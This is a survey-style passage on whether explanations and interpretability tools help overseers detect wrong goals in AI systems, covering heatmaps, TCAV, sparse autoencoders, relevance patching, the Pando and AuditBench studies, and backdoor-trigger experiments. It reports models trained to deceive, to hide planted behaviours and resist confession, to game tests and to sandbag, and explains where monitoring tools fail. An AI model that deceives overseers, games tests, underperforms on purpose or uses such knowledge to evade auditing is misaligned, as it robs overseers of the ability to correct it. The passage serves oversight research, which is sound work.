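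Justifications are probably the least useful kind of explanation for detecting wrong goals. A misaligned system can give the same justification as an aligned one when it makes the same decision, and a deceptive system can invent a justification when its decision differs. Overseers can still catch ordinary errors by checking the stated facts, and a system might openly state an aim they reject. Otherwise, good justifications would probably make people more willing to accept both good and bad decisions. In signal detection terms, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would both fall, and $d'$, which measures how well people tell bad decisions from good ones, would stay about the same.

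## Do people notice a wrong cue when shown which inputs mattered?

Feature attribution provides part of a causal explanation. A heatmap over an X-ray shows roughly which areas influenced the diagnosis, but not how the model used them. That might be enough to catch a wrong rule. If the brightest area is a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, the overseer can probably tell that the rule is wrong without knowing how the model used the tag.

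Researchers have mostly tested this with spurious cues, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no meaningful connection to it. A well-known example is a classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow behind them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that test images often contain the same coincidences as the training images. Accuracy therefore stays high, and nobody has a reason to look further. The CoinRun agent's wrong goal would have gone unnoticed on the training levels for the same reason, so spurious cues are a useful, if imperfect, stand-in for misgeneralized goals.

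### How heatmaps and concept scores work

The simplest heatmap for images is gradient saliency. A network gives an image $x$ a score $h_k(x)$ for each class $k$, such as "wolf". For the pixel at position $(a,b)$, the saliency is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly:

$$\left|\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}\right|$$

In a saliency map, the brightest pixels are those to which the network's score is most sensitive. SmoothGrad, a popular variant, averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. A bright patch doesn't show whether the network responded to it as snow, as fur or just as a change in brightness. Each map also covers only one image, so the overseer has to look at many to work out a general rule.

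Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method that uses human concepts instead of pixels. They call it TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. Someone who wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras would proceed as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things, and some random pictures for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the internal values $f_l(x)$ at some layer $l$.
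3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The vector $v_C$ at right angles to the boundary points towards "striped".
4. For each zebra picture, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score: $S(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$.
5. Take the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

The user has to think of a concept before the method can test it. Any set of pictures yields a vector, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5.

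### Early experiments

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people can read saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, then removed the captions to check whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much each had mattered. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people could use them.

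An earlier experiment had a much more encouraging result. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got two wrong, labelling a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing which parts of the pictures mattered, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After they saw the same pictures with the influential areas marked, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

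Nobody had told the students about the snow, so an attribution can apparently lead people to suspect a wrong cue. But nearly half of the students already suspected the snow before they saw the explanations, and the classifier's two mistakes were a strong hint. The experiment had no comparison group that took a second look without explanations. The students also didn't judge a good classifier, so the experiment can't show whether they became better at telling good classifiers from bad ones or just more suspicious.

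*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) compared a normal model with flawed ones. In the study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model for sale. With the three kinds of heatmap tested, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for the normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most people said the heatmaps of the background-reliant model didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because of its predictions. Predictions wouldn't help people detect a model that relies on the wrong cue but gets the right answers.

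### Known and unknown cues

These experiments did not show what happens when users don't know what to look for. The same group studied this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), using X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs. To create a flawed model, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class.

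To confirm that a model relied on the cue $c$, they added it to images that the model $f$ didn't assign to the cue's class $j$, and measured how often the prediction switched to $j$. In slightly simplified notation, this spurious score is

$$P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

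Then they compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. The table has the ranges for four attribution methods on the hand X-rays.

| Measure | What it compares | Hospital tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | The spurious model's heatmap for an image with the cue, and an ideal heatmap of the cue alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
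| Cause for concern | The spurious and the normal model's heatmaps for images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | The spurious and the normal model's heatmaps for images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A good method would score high on the first measure and low on the other two. The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image but largely missed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model didn't use it, which explains the false-alarm scores.

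Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps of images without the cue wouldn't alert anyone. This is debatable, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, so the two models' heatmaps looked different. But an overseer usually has only one model and wouldn't know what a normal heatmap looks like. People did well when Ribeiro and colleagues showed them explanations of two text classifiers side by side, one trained on cleaner data, and asked which would work better in the real world.

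TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised few false alarms, but it didn't reveal the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the spurious and normal models' scores didn't differ detectably.

The last part of the study was an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that was told about possible spurious cues or one that wasn't. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") for deployment. They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on the prediction, or only the predictions. These were the median ratings:

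| | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: spurious model | Warned: normal model | Warned: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious model, and only with the warning. Adebayo and colleagues limit this success to visible cues.

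The median ratings suggest that the explanations helped a little even without a warning. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. In the TCAV group, the medians for both models were one point lower among people who were warned, so the gap between the models was unchanged. This looks more like people being stricter with both models than being better at telling them apart, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle it.

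Still, given how these methods work, they probably confirm suspicions more easily than they create them. To find the tag with a heatmap, an overseer has to pick an image that contains it, ask about the class it goes with, and recognize that it shouldn't matter. To find it with TCAV, they have to think of testing for tags. Some studies do much of this work for participants. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, the instructions explain shortcut learning, describe the wolf and the snow, and ask people to mark the concepts that seem irrelevant. Success at that task wouldn't show that people would have become suspicious on their own.

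Someone who already suspects that the tag affects the diagnosis may not need an explanation either. They can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changes, which is what the spurious score measures.

### Information that people don't use

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than Adebayo and colleagues' measures suggest. They showed that the measures don't reliably distinguish a useless method from a good one. In a simulated test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, almost as high as the 1 scored by ideal heatmaps.

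They instead trained a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a spurious model. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models on simple images of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, and its accuracy on the other 30 of each kind is the divergence score. Random guessing would give 0.5. Heatmaps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of images and between 0.99 and 1.00 on another. On the second set, the classifier was almost always right even for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class, where a person would see nothing suspicious.

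Cardozo and colleagues didn't test any people. The divergence score measures what a trained machine can extract, which is closer to what Guo and colleagues call the value for an ideal user than to the behavioral value. The cue was also unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same flaw, all labelled as spurious. An overseer who faces a new kind of misalignment has no such examples. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiment with 200 people, but it suggests that better tools could extract more information from the same heatmaps.

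Even an obvious clue may not help people much. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) trained two models to detect buses and trains, but replaced the buses and trains in one model's training images with cars, vans and trucks. That model was good at detecting the wrong thing, so it is a closer analogue of a wrong goal than most. Participants judged which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images. Some saw heatmaps made with a standard method, either SmoothGrad or GradCAM. Others saw artificial "oracle" heatmaps, designed so that the difference between the two models' maps always revealed the answer.

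People got 67.8% right without explanations and 75.6% with the oracle, which wasn't a significant difference. With SmoothGrad they got only 48.9%. The study had only 42 usable participants across seven groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But people could have scored 100% by using the oracle, and they scored well below that.

The oracle may have helped people describe the flaw. Of the 12 people who saw it, 5 mentioned that one model mistook cars or other vehicles for buses and trains, compared with 1 of the 6 without explanations and 3 of the 24 with standard heatmaps. These numbers are too small to rely on. If the effect is real, it matters for oversight, because someone who realizes that a model detects cars can withdraw it even if they misjudge some cases.

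In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer, and explanations seem to have distracted them. The model's negative answers never changed, which 5 of the 6 people without explanations noticed, compared with only 3 of the 24 with standard heatmaps. Some of the others came up with elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour.

### What the newer studies add

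Heatmaps can highlight a cue even when it was uninformative in training. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned, using classifiers trained on photographs of cats and dogs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, and the models learned to use it. In another, half of each had one, so it was uninformative. All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in both versions. Whether the watermark had been informative explained at most 3% of the variation in that area's importance. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

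The study had no human participants, and other models or methods might do better. But its results mean that a heatmap can seem to confirm a false suspicion. An overseer who worries about the watermark will see it highlighted whether or not the model uses it, so the heatmap should barely change their mind. This weakens a famous example in which researchers used a heatmap to discover that a classifier recognized horses by a photographer's watermark. The heatmap might well have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it. Misleading heatmaps can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were worse at predicting a model's decisions when they saw maps that contained no information about it than when they saw no maps. Results from one task don't carry over reliably to another, either. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*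 (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,150 people and found that the usefulness of attribution methods varied widely across three scenarios.

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) studied how people interpret concepts by having 59 participants rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each judgment came with five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was apparently relying on the irrelevant background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity might mean the AI wouldn't recognize other images.

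Participants rated the AI at 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which wasn't a significant difference. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred the varied backgrounds. When the pictures differed in how far the person stood from the tracks, a sign that the AI was ignoring the most important feature, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. Müller and Klausing suspect that participants judged whether a feature matters for danger, which is an easier question than whether the AI was using it. The participants weren't railway experts, and they rated the AI rather than deciding whether to deploy it, but the result suggests that people need a fairly specific suspicion, not just a general warning, to notice a wrong cue.

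Software might suggest possible cues, so that people only have to recognize a wrong one, which is easier than imagining it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, search a classifier's explanations for recurring sounds and give people a list to check. The method revealed, for example, that a model used laughter to predict applause. But this works only if the software can pick out the cue. When Adebayo and colleagues tried a similar approach for images, it isolated the hospital tag in just 25% of examples and failed on the stripes and the blur.

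### From a wrong cue to a wrong goal

The difficulty with unknown cues should carry over to misgeneralized goals, which are also proxies learned in training. An overseer who has never thought of "go right" as a possible goal is unlikely to get the idea from a heatmap.

A wrong goal is probably harder to spot in other ways. A heatmap can highlight a hospital tag, which anyone can see has nothing to do with bone age, but no particular pixels correspond to the goal "go right". On a CoinRun training level, a faithful heatmap of an agent that just goes right might highlight the ground and the enemies, which a coin-seeking agent also has to take into account. People would have to notice that the coin wasn't highlighted, which would be the only clue. If heatmaps of game-playing agents highlight whatever stands out, as Clark and colleagues' did for photographs, they might highlight the coin even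 though the agent isn't seeking it.

TCAV could work better for someone who already had the right suspicion. They could collect levels with the coin on the left and test whether that concept raises the agent's score for moving left. But they could also just put the coin on the left and watch what the agent does. The concept test would mainly be useful where testing the system in changed conditions is dangerous or expensive, or where the system might detect that it is being tested.

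## Does inspecting a model's internal workings reveal a hidden rule or aim?

A causal-mechanistic explanation describes what the network did with its input, which a heatmap doesn't show. This should help with an aim like "go right" that doesn't correspond to any particular pixels. Its main appeal, though, is that it doesn't depend on the model's own account of its decisions, which may be false because of the model's training or because the model is deceptive. Even then, someone with the right tools could in principle find the calculations behind those decisions inside the network.

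Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that a mechanistic explanation, one based on a model's internal workings, can seem plausible yet match nothing in the model. One way to test such an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in new cases.

### Three kinds of tool

It would be convenient to read a network one neuron at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder, which has a single hidden layer that may be millions of neurons wide, tries to separate them. It turns the model's internal values $x$ at some layer into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and then reconstructs $x$ from that list:

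$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the simplest version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. Another language model usually writes the names, which are guesses based on texts where the feature is strong. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design, aims and experimental settings make it hard to draw conclusions about how well this works.

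Circuit tracing links features into a graph by estimating how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. It relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Because the graph includes the features' estimated effects on each other, it is closer to a full causal-mechanistic explanation than a list of features is.

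Relevance patching estimates the results of an experiment called activation patching. Suppose a language model reads "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers also run the model on a version with the names swapped. They then copy the values of one component $n$ from the second run into the first, and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes. If $L$ is that preference, $x$ the original text and $x'$ the altered one, the component's effect is

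$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(x \mid do(n \leftarrow n(x'))) - L(x)\,\big]$$

This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, but large models have too many components to test one by one. A method that needs less computation estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the component's values by the gradient of $L$, but it can be badly wrong in deep networks. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides each part's relevance among the parts that fed into it, keeping the total the same. For one type of layer in the language model GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the results of real patching was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for the new ones.

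### Pando: planted rules and true or false reasons

One way to test such tools is to plant a secret in a model and see whether an investigator finds it more often with the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out a flaw in many of these tests, which they call the elicitation confounder. If the investigator could have found the secret just by questioning the model, an apparent gain from the tool may come from better questioning and not from information about the model's internals.

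To control for it, they trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule, and varied what they trained the models to say about that rule. Each case listed ten facts about a car to buy, a film to watch or a request that might violate a policy. The rule was a decision tree that used one to four of those facts. In the policy scenario, for example, the answer might depend on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

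A third of the models learned to give a faithful reason after each decision. Another third learned to give reasons from a different tree, which used none of the facts in the real rule. The rest learned only to make the decisions. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed the planted rule in more than 95% of test cases.

AI systems used the tools. GPT-5.1 received ten cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those cases, and wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cases. For comparison, GPT-5.1 sometimes received the model's stated reasons instead of a tool's output. To get these reasons, the researchers started the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", and let the model continue.

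The table shows the percentage of the other cases that the predictors got right. Random guessing would get about half right.

| Added to the ten cases | Models trained to give faithful reasons | Models not trained to give reasons | Models trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
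| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When models' explanations of themselves were faithful, asking for those explanations worked as well as or better than every white-box tool. When the explanations were false, or the models hadn't learned to give any, the two gradient-based methods (plain gradients and relevance patching) added about 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any condition.

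An overseer usually doesn't know which kind of model they have. Going by these averages, if the unfaithful models all give false reasons, asking a model for its reasons works better than relevance patching only when more than about 70% of models are faithful. If the unfaithful models instead haven't learned to give reasons, the threshold is about 58%. Relevance patching worked about equally well in all three conditions, while the value of asking depended heavily on the model's training. That pattern is probably more general than the thresholds, which are specific to this experiment.

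Accuracy may understate the benefit for oversight. Zhong and colleagues also compared the facts named in the inferred rule with those in the real one, using F1, which penalizes both leaving out real facts and including wrong ones. For models not trained to give reasons, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. With four-fact rules, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, while accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because ten cases are too few to show much about the exact thresholds in a complicated tree. But an overseer who learns that a model's decisions depend on whether logging is on has good reason to be suspicious, even without knowing the thresholds.

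False reasons somewhat misled the predictors that relied on them, which named facts from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. An overseer with both the stated reasons and the relevance scores could look for conflicts between them, such as a model that cites the user's authorization when its decision depended on logging. This seems the most direct way to use the scores against deception, but the main experiment didn't test it because it provided only one extra source at a time.

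### The most a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain from a tool. Let $D$ be the decisions already seen, $V$ whatever the model has said about its reasons, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor without the tool, and $A_W$ the accuracy of the best possible predictor with it. This predictor plays the same role as the ideal user in Guo and colleagues' framework. Then

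$$A_0 \;\le\; A_W \;\le\; A_0 + \sqrt{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)\,/\,2}$$

The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. The lower limit holds because the predictor can ignore the tool. The upper limit holds because a tool helps an ideal predictor only by changing the probability they assign to a yes. The gain in accuracy can't exceed the average size of that change, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that average in terms of $I$.

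If the model's stated reasons are already enough to predict its decisions, no white-box tool can improve the predictions, however accurately it describes the network. Otherwise, the limit on improvement isn't very restrictive, because the minimum information needed for a gain of 5 percentage points is 0.005 nats per decision, less than a hundredth of a bit. That much information doesn't guarantee the gain, and in practice a predictor can do worse with a tool than without it.

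### Why most of the tools didn't help

To find out what the tools were measuring, Zhong and colleagues recorded how highly each tool scored the five facts about each car that had two possible values, such as its colour. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores depended on which fact was scored, on its value and on whether that fact was in the planted rule.

Whether the fact was in the rule explained an additional 55.5% of the variation for relevance patching, 19.0% for plain gradients, and at most 2.3% for the other tools analysed. For the logit lens, which shows the words the model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer, almost half of the variation depended on which fact it was.

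Most of the tools showed what the input was about but not what the model based its decision on. When the input mentions a black BMW, the model's features for "black" and "BMW" are active whether or not the colour affects its recommendation. The heatmaps in Clark and colleagues' study similarly highlighted a watermark whether or not it had been informative. But gradients did better here, perhaps because the inputs were short texts with ten clearly separated facts.

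In Guo and colleagues' test with toxic comments, a few sparse autoencoder features contained nearly all the necessary information, but the reader missed most of it. In Pando, by contrast, scores based on the autoencoder features were no better than chance at picking out the facts in the rule, so even a perfect reader of those scores could not have told which facts mattered. The reason might be that Zhong and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders built for the original Gemma and planted the rules afterwards, so the autoencoders may have had no features for the new rules. An autoencoder trained on the altered models might do better.

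The methods that worked use the model's internals, but in Pando they output a score for each fact in the input, so they are feature attribution and don't really describe a mechanism. The result therefore supports the idea that information about causes helps when a model's own account is missing or false, but it doesn't show that describing internal parts helps. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, likewise found no uplift from three tools that read internal values, whose outputs almost never stated what caused what.

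Better presentation of the same information didn't help much either. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the predictor, but the agent tested 78 variants and gained only one or two points of accuracy over relevance patching. Still, these were very small models with simple rules, and unlike a real investigator, the predictor couldn't choose which cases to look at.

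### AuditBench: from evidence to a conclusion

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models with behaviours that were more like hidden aims. The models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

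The researchers instilled each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. With 14 behaviours and four combinations of methods, this produced 56 models.

The investigator was again an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. After each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and configuration.

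With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools did not inspect the model's internals. In one, a helper model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with this tool, 53.2% with a similar one that had the target write users' messages, and 51.6% with another that forced the first words of the target's replies.

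White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

Individual cases were more encouraging. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that used only prompts.

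Sheshadri and colleagues describe a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool's output contains good evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right conclusion. They suggest three reasons:

- Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue plain text, it never did so, and the automated version of that tool may have worked so well partly because it didn't leave this to the agent.
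- Noise leads agents astray. One tool, honesty steering, changed the target's internal values to make it more honest, but it often led the target to admit to misalignment that it didn't have. Success fell to 22.3%.
- It is harder to come up with the right hypothesis than to check it. One model wrote programs that passed particular tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming, but the agent just asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

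These results depend a lot on how well researchers build the tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better version of honesty steering let the agent find 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the document-trained models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Access to the model's internals therefore helped a lot, but the agent still learned about the behaviours from the steered model's answers. Steering made those answers more revealing without explaining the mechanism behind the behaviours.

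The elicitation confounder also applies to AuditBench, because the agent could question the models as much as its budget allowed. In a separate set of models, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model mentioned its planted bias and how often an agent uncovered it without white-box tools. An agent's success may therefore reflect how readily the target mentions its bias more than how good the tools are.

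Some of the tested models may also have shown too little of their planted behaviour for anyone to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and only 7 met preregistered standards for showing the planted behaviour clearly. This matters less for the main results, which used the Llama versions, because those all showed their planted behaviour more often than the untrained model did.

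### Tests with people

The largest test with people used image classifiers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a network. For example, a smiley emoji made it label almost any picture a bullfrog, and a fork made it label a picture a cicada about 31% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 points, so a standard test might well have raised no suspicion.

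Feature synthesis generates pictures that strongly push the network towards a chosen answer. If the network has learned to associate forks with cicadas, the pictures generated for "cicada" may contain something like a fork. Users don't need to have thought of forks or have a picture of one, which avoids a major weakness of heatmaps and concept scores. The 16 attribution methods that Casper and colleagues tested mostly struggled to outperform a simple edge detector, even on images containing the trigger.

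A thousand people took part in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one synthesis method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Participants who saw the best single method answered 49% correctly. The group that saw all nine methods did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

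The most mechanistic method in the test, which visualized inner neurons that strongly affected the answer, was one of the less useful. It helped people less than pictures generated directly for the answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks recognize a trigger through patterns across many neurons, and that looking at single neurons turns up many irrelevant features.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one team in a follow-up competition beat the record of 49%. The teams also had to find four secret triggers, and two of the five entries found all of them. One of the two used a version of TCAV that takes words instead of example pictures, and looked for concepts that affected the altered network but not a clean one. This comparison requires a clean model, which an overseer often doesn't have. Triggers that changed the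 style of the whole picture, such as by giving it the texture of elephant skin, remained very hard to find.

People did better than chance with these tools, but the task was easier than real oversight. The organizers had already determined which answer the trigger produced, and the right trigger was always among the eight options. Every network in the experiment with 1,000 people had a trigger, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people would report one that wasn't there.

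Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four teams of human experts discovered a language model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four experts had to work out which of five language models were deliberately underperforming. They classified only one of the five correctly, or two once they could also train the models. A tool that read the internal values had given the right indication for one model, but the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

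### What carries over to human overseers

If a tool's output contains nothing about which facts affect the decision, neither a person nor an AI agent can learn that from it. So the finding that Pando's autoencoder scores were uninformative applies to people too, at least for the same tools and similar models.

Failures to use information carry over less directly from AI agents to people. A patient expert might use a tool more persistently than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, or recognize a cluster of programming features as a clue. But even after Zhong and colleagues cut their circuit traces to fit GPT-5.1's context window, the traces were about 200,000 tokens long, far more than an overseer could read for each decision. AI agents' success rates therefore don't reliably estimate people's success rates, or even set upper or lower limits on them.

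Evidence from both kinds of user fits the expectation that a clear account of a few relevant features is more useful than a fuller account of the network. GPT-5.1 did better with a relevance score for each fact than with a long trace, and Casper and colleagues' participants did better with pictures for the answer itself than with pictures for inner neurons.

For now, white-box tools seem most useful for suggesting hypotheses that people can then check by other means. The autoencoder in AuditBench gave the agent a reason to ask about AI regulation, though it didn't prove that the model opposed it. An overseer could use the tool in the same way, or let an agent search and then check its guesses. In AuditBench, the second option would mean checking up to ten guesses, most of them wrong even when the investigation succeeded.

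False alarms could be a bigger problem than one would expect from these success rates. Every model in Pando and AuditBench had something planted in it, so neither test measures how often a tool would lead someone to suspect a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues included three harmless models, which had odd habits or an inflated size to confuse the investigators. The investigators flagged all three in the first phase of the exercise.

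## Does comparison with a rejected alternative reveal wrong priorities?

Some systems optimize an objective that a programmer wrote down, so finding it doesn't require a white-box tool. A route planner, for example, typically minimizes a weighted sum of quantities such as time and risk. The weights can still be wrong in a way that's hard to see, because the plan looks competent and each objective is sensible even when the balance between them isn't the one the overseer wants. A contrastive explanation might help by showing what the chosen plan gives up relative to a rejected alternative.

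*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) tested this directly in an experiment where participants had to notice that a system was pursuing the wrong objective, rather than that it had made a mistake.

### The delivery robot

A simulated robot has to carry a package through a building. It should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of areas where it would disturb people. For each possible route $\pi$, the planner calculates an expected total $J_i(\pi)$ for each objective $i$ (travel time, collisions and intrusiveness). It then picks the route with the lowest weighted cost:

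$$C(\pi) = \sum_i k_i\, J_i(\pi)$$

The weights $k_i$ are the robot's priorities. To find an alternative worth comparing, the software takes one objective, such as travel time, and solves the planning problem again. This time the route has to be faster than the chosen one by some margin, and time counts for very little in the weighted sum:

$$\min_{\pi'} \; \sum_{j \neq i} k_j\, J_j(\pi') + k_i'\, J_i(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi') \le \theta_i$$

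Here $k_i'$ is a small weight and $\theta_i$ is the level that objective $i$ must reach. The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other route does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The software repeats this for collisions and intrusiveness, skipping any objective that the chosen route already achieves as well as possible. With a tiny margin, the alternative might be almost identical to the chosen route and show no real tradeoff. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest a larger margin, which the solver may fall short of by accepting a penalty.

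A template turns each comparison into text. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), a talk by the same group, gives an example in which the robot chooses a route that takes 5 minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions and some intrusion. Another route would take 4 minutes, but with 0.4 expected collisions and a lot of intrusion. The explanation includes these figures, then reads, "I decided not to do that because the reduced time is not worth" the extra collisions and intrusiveness.

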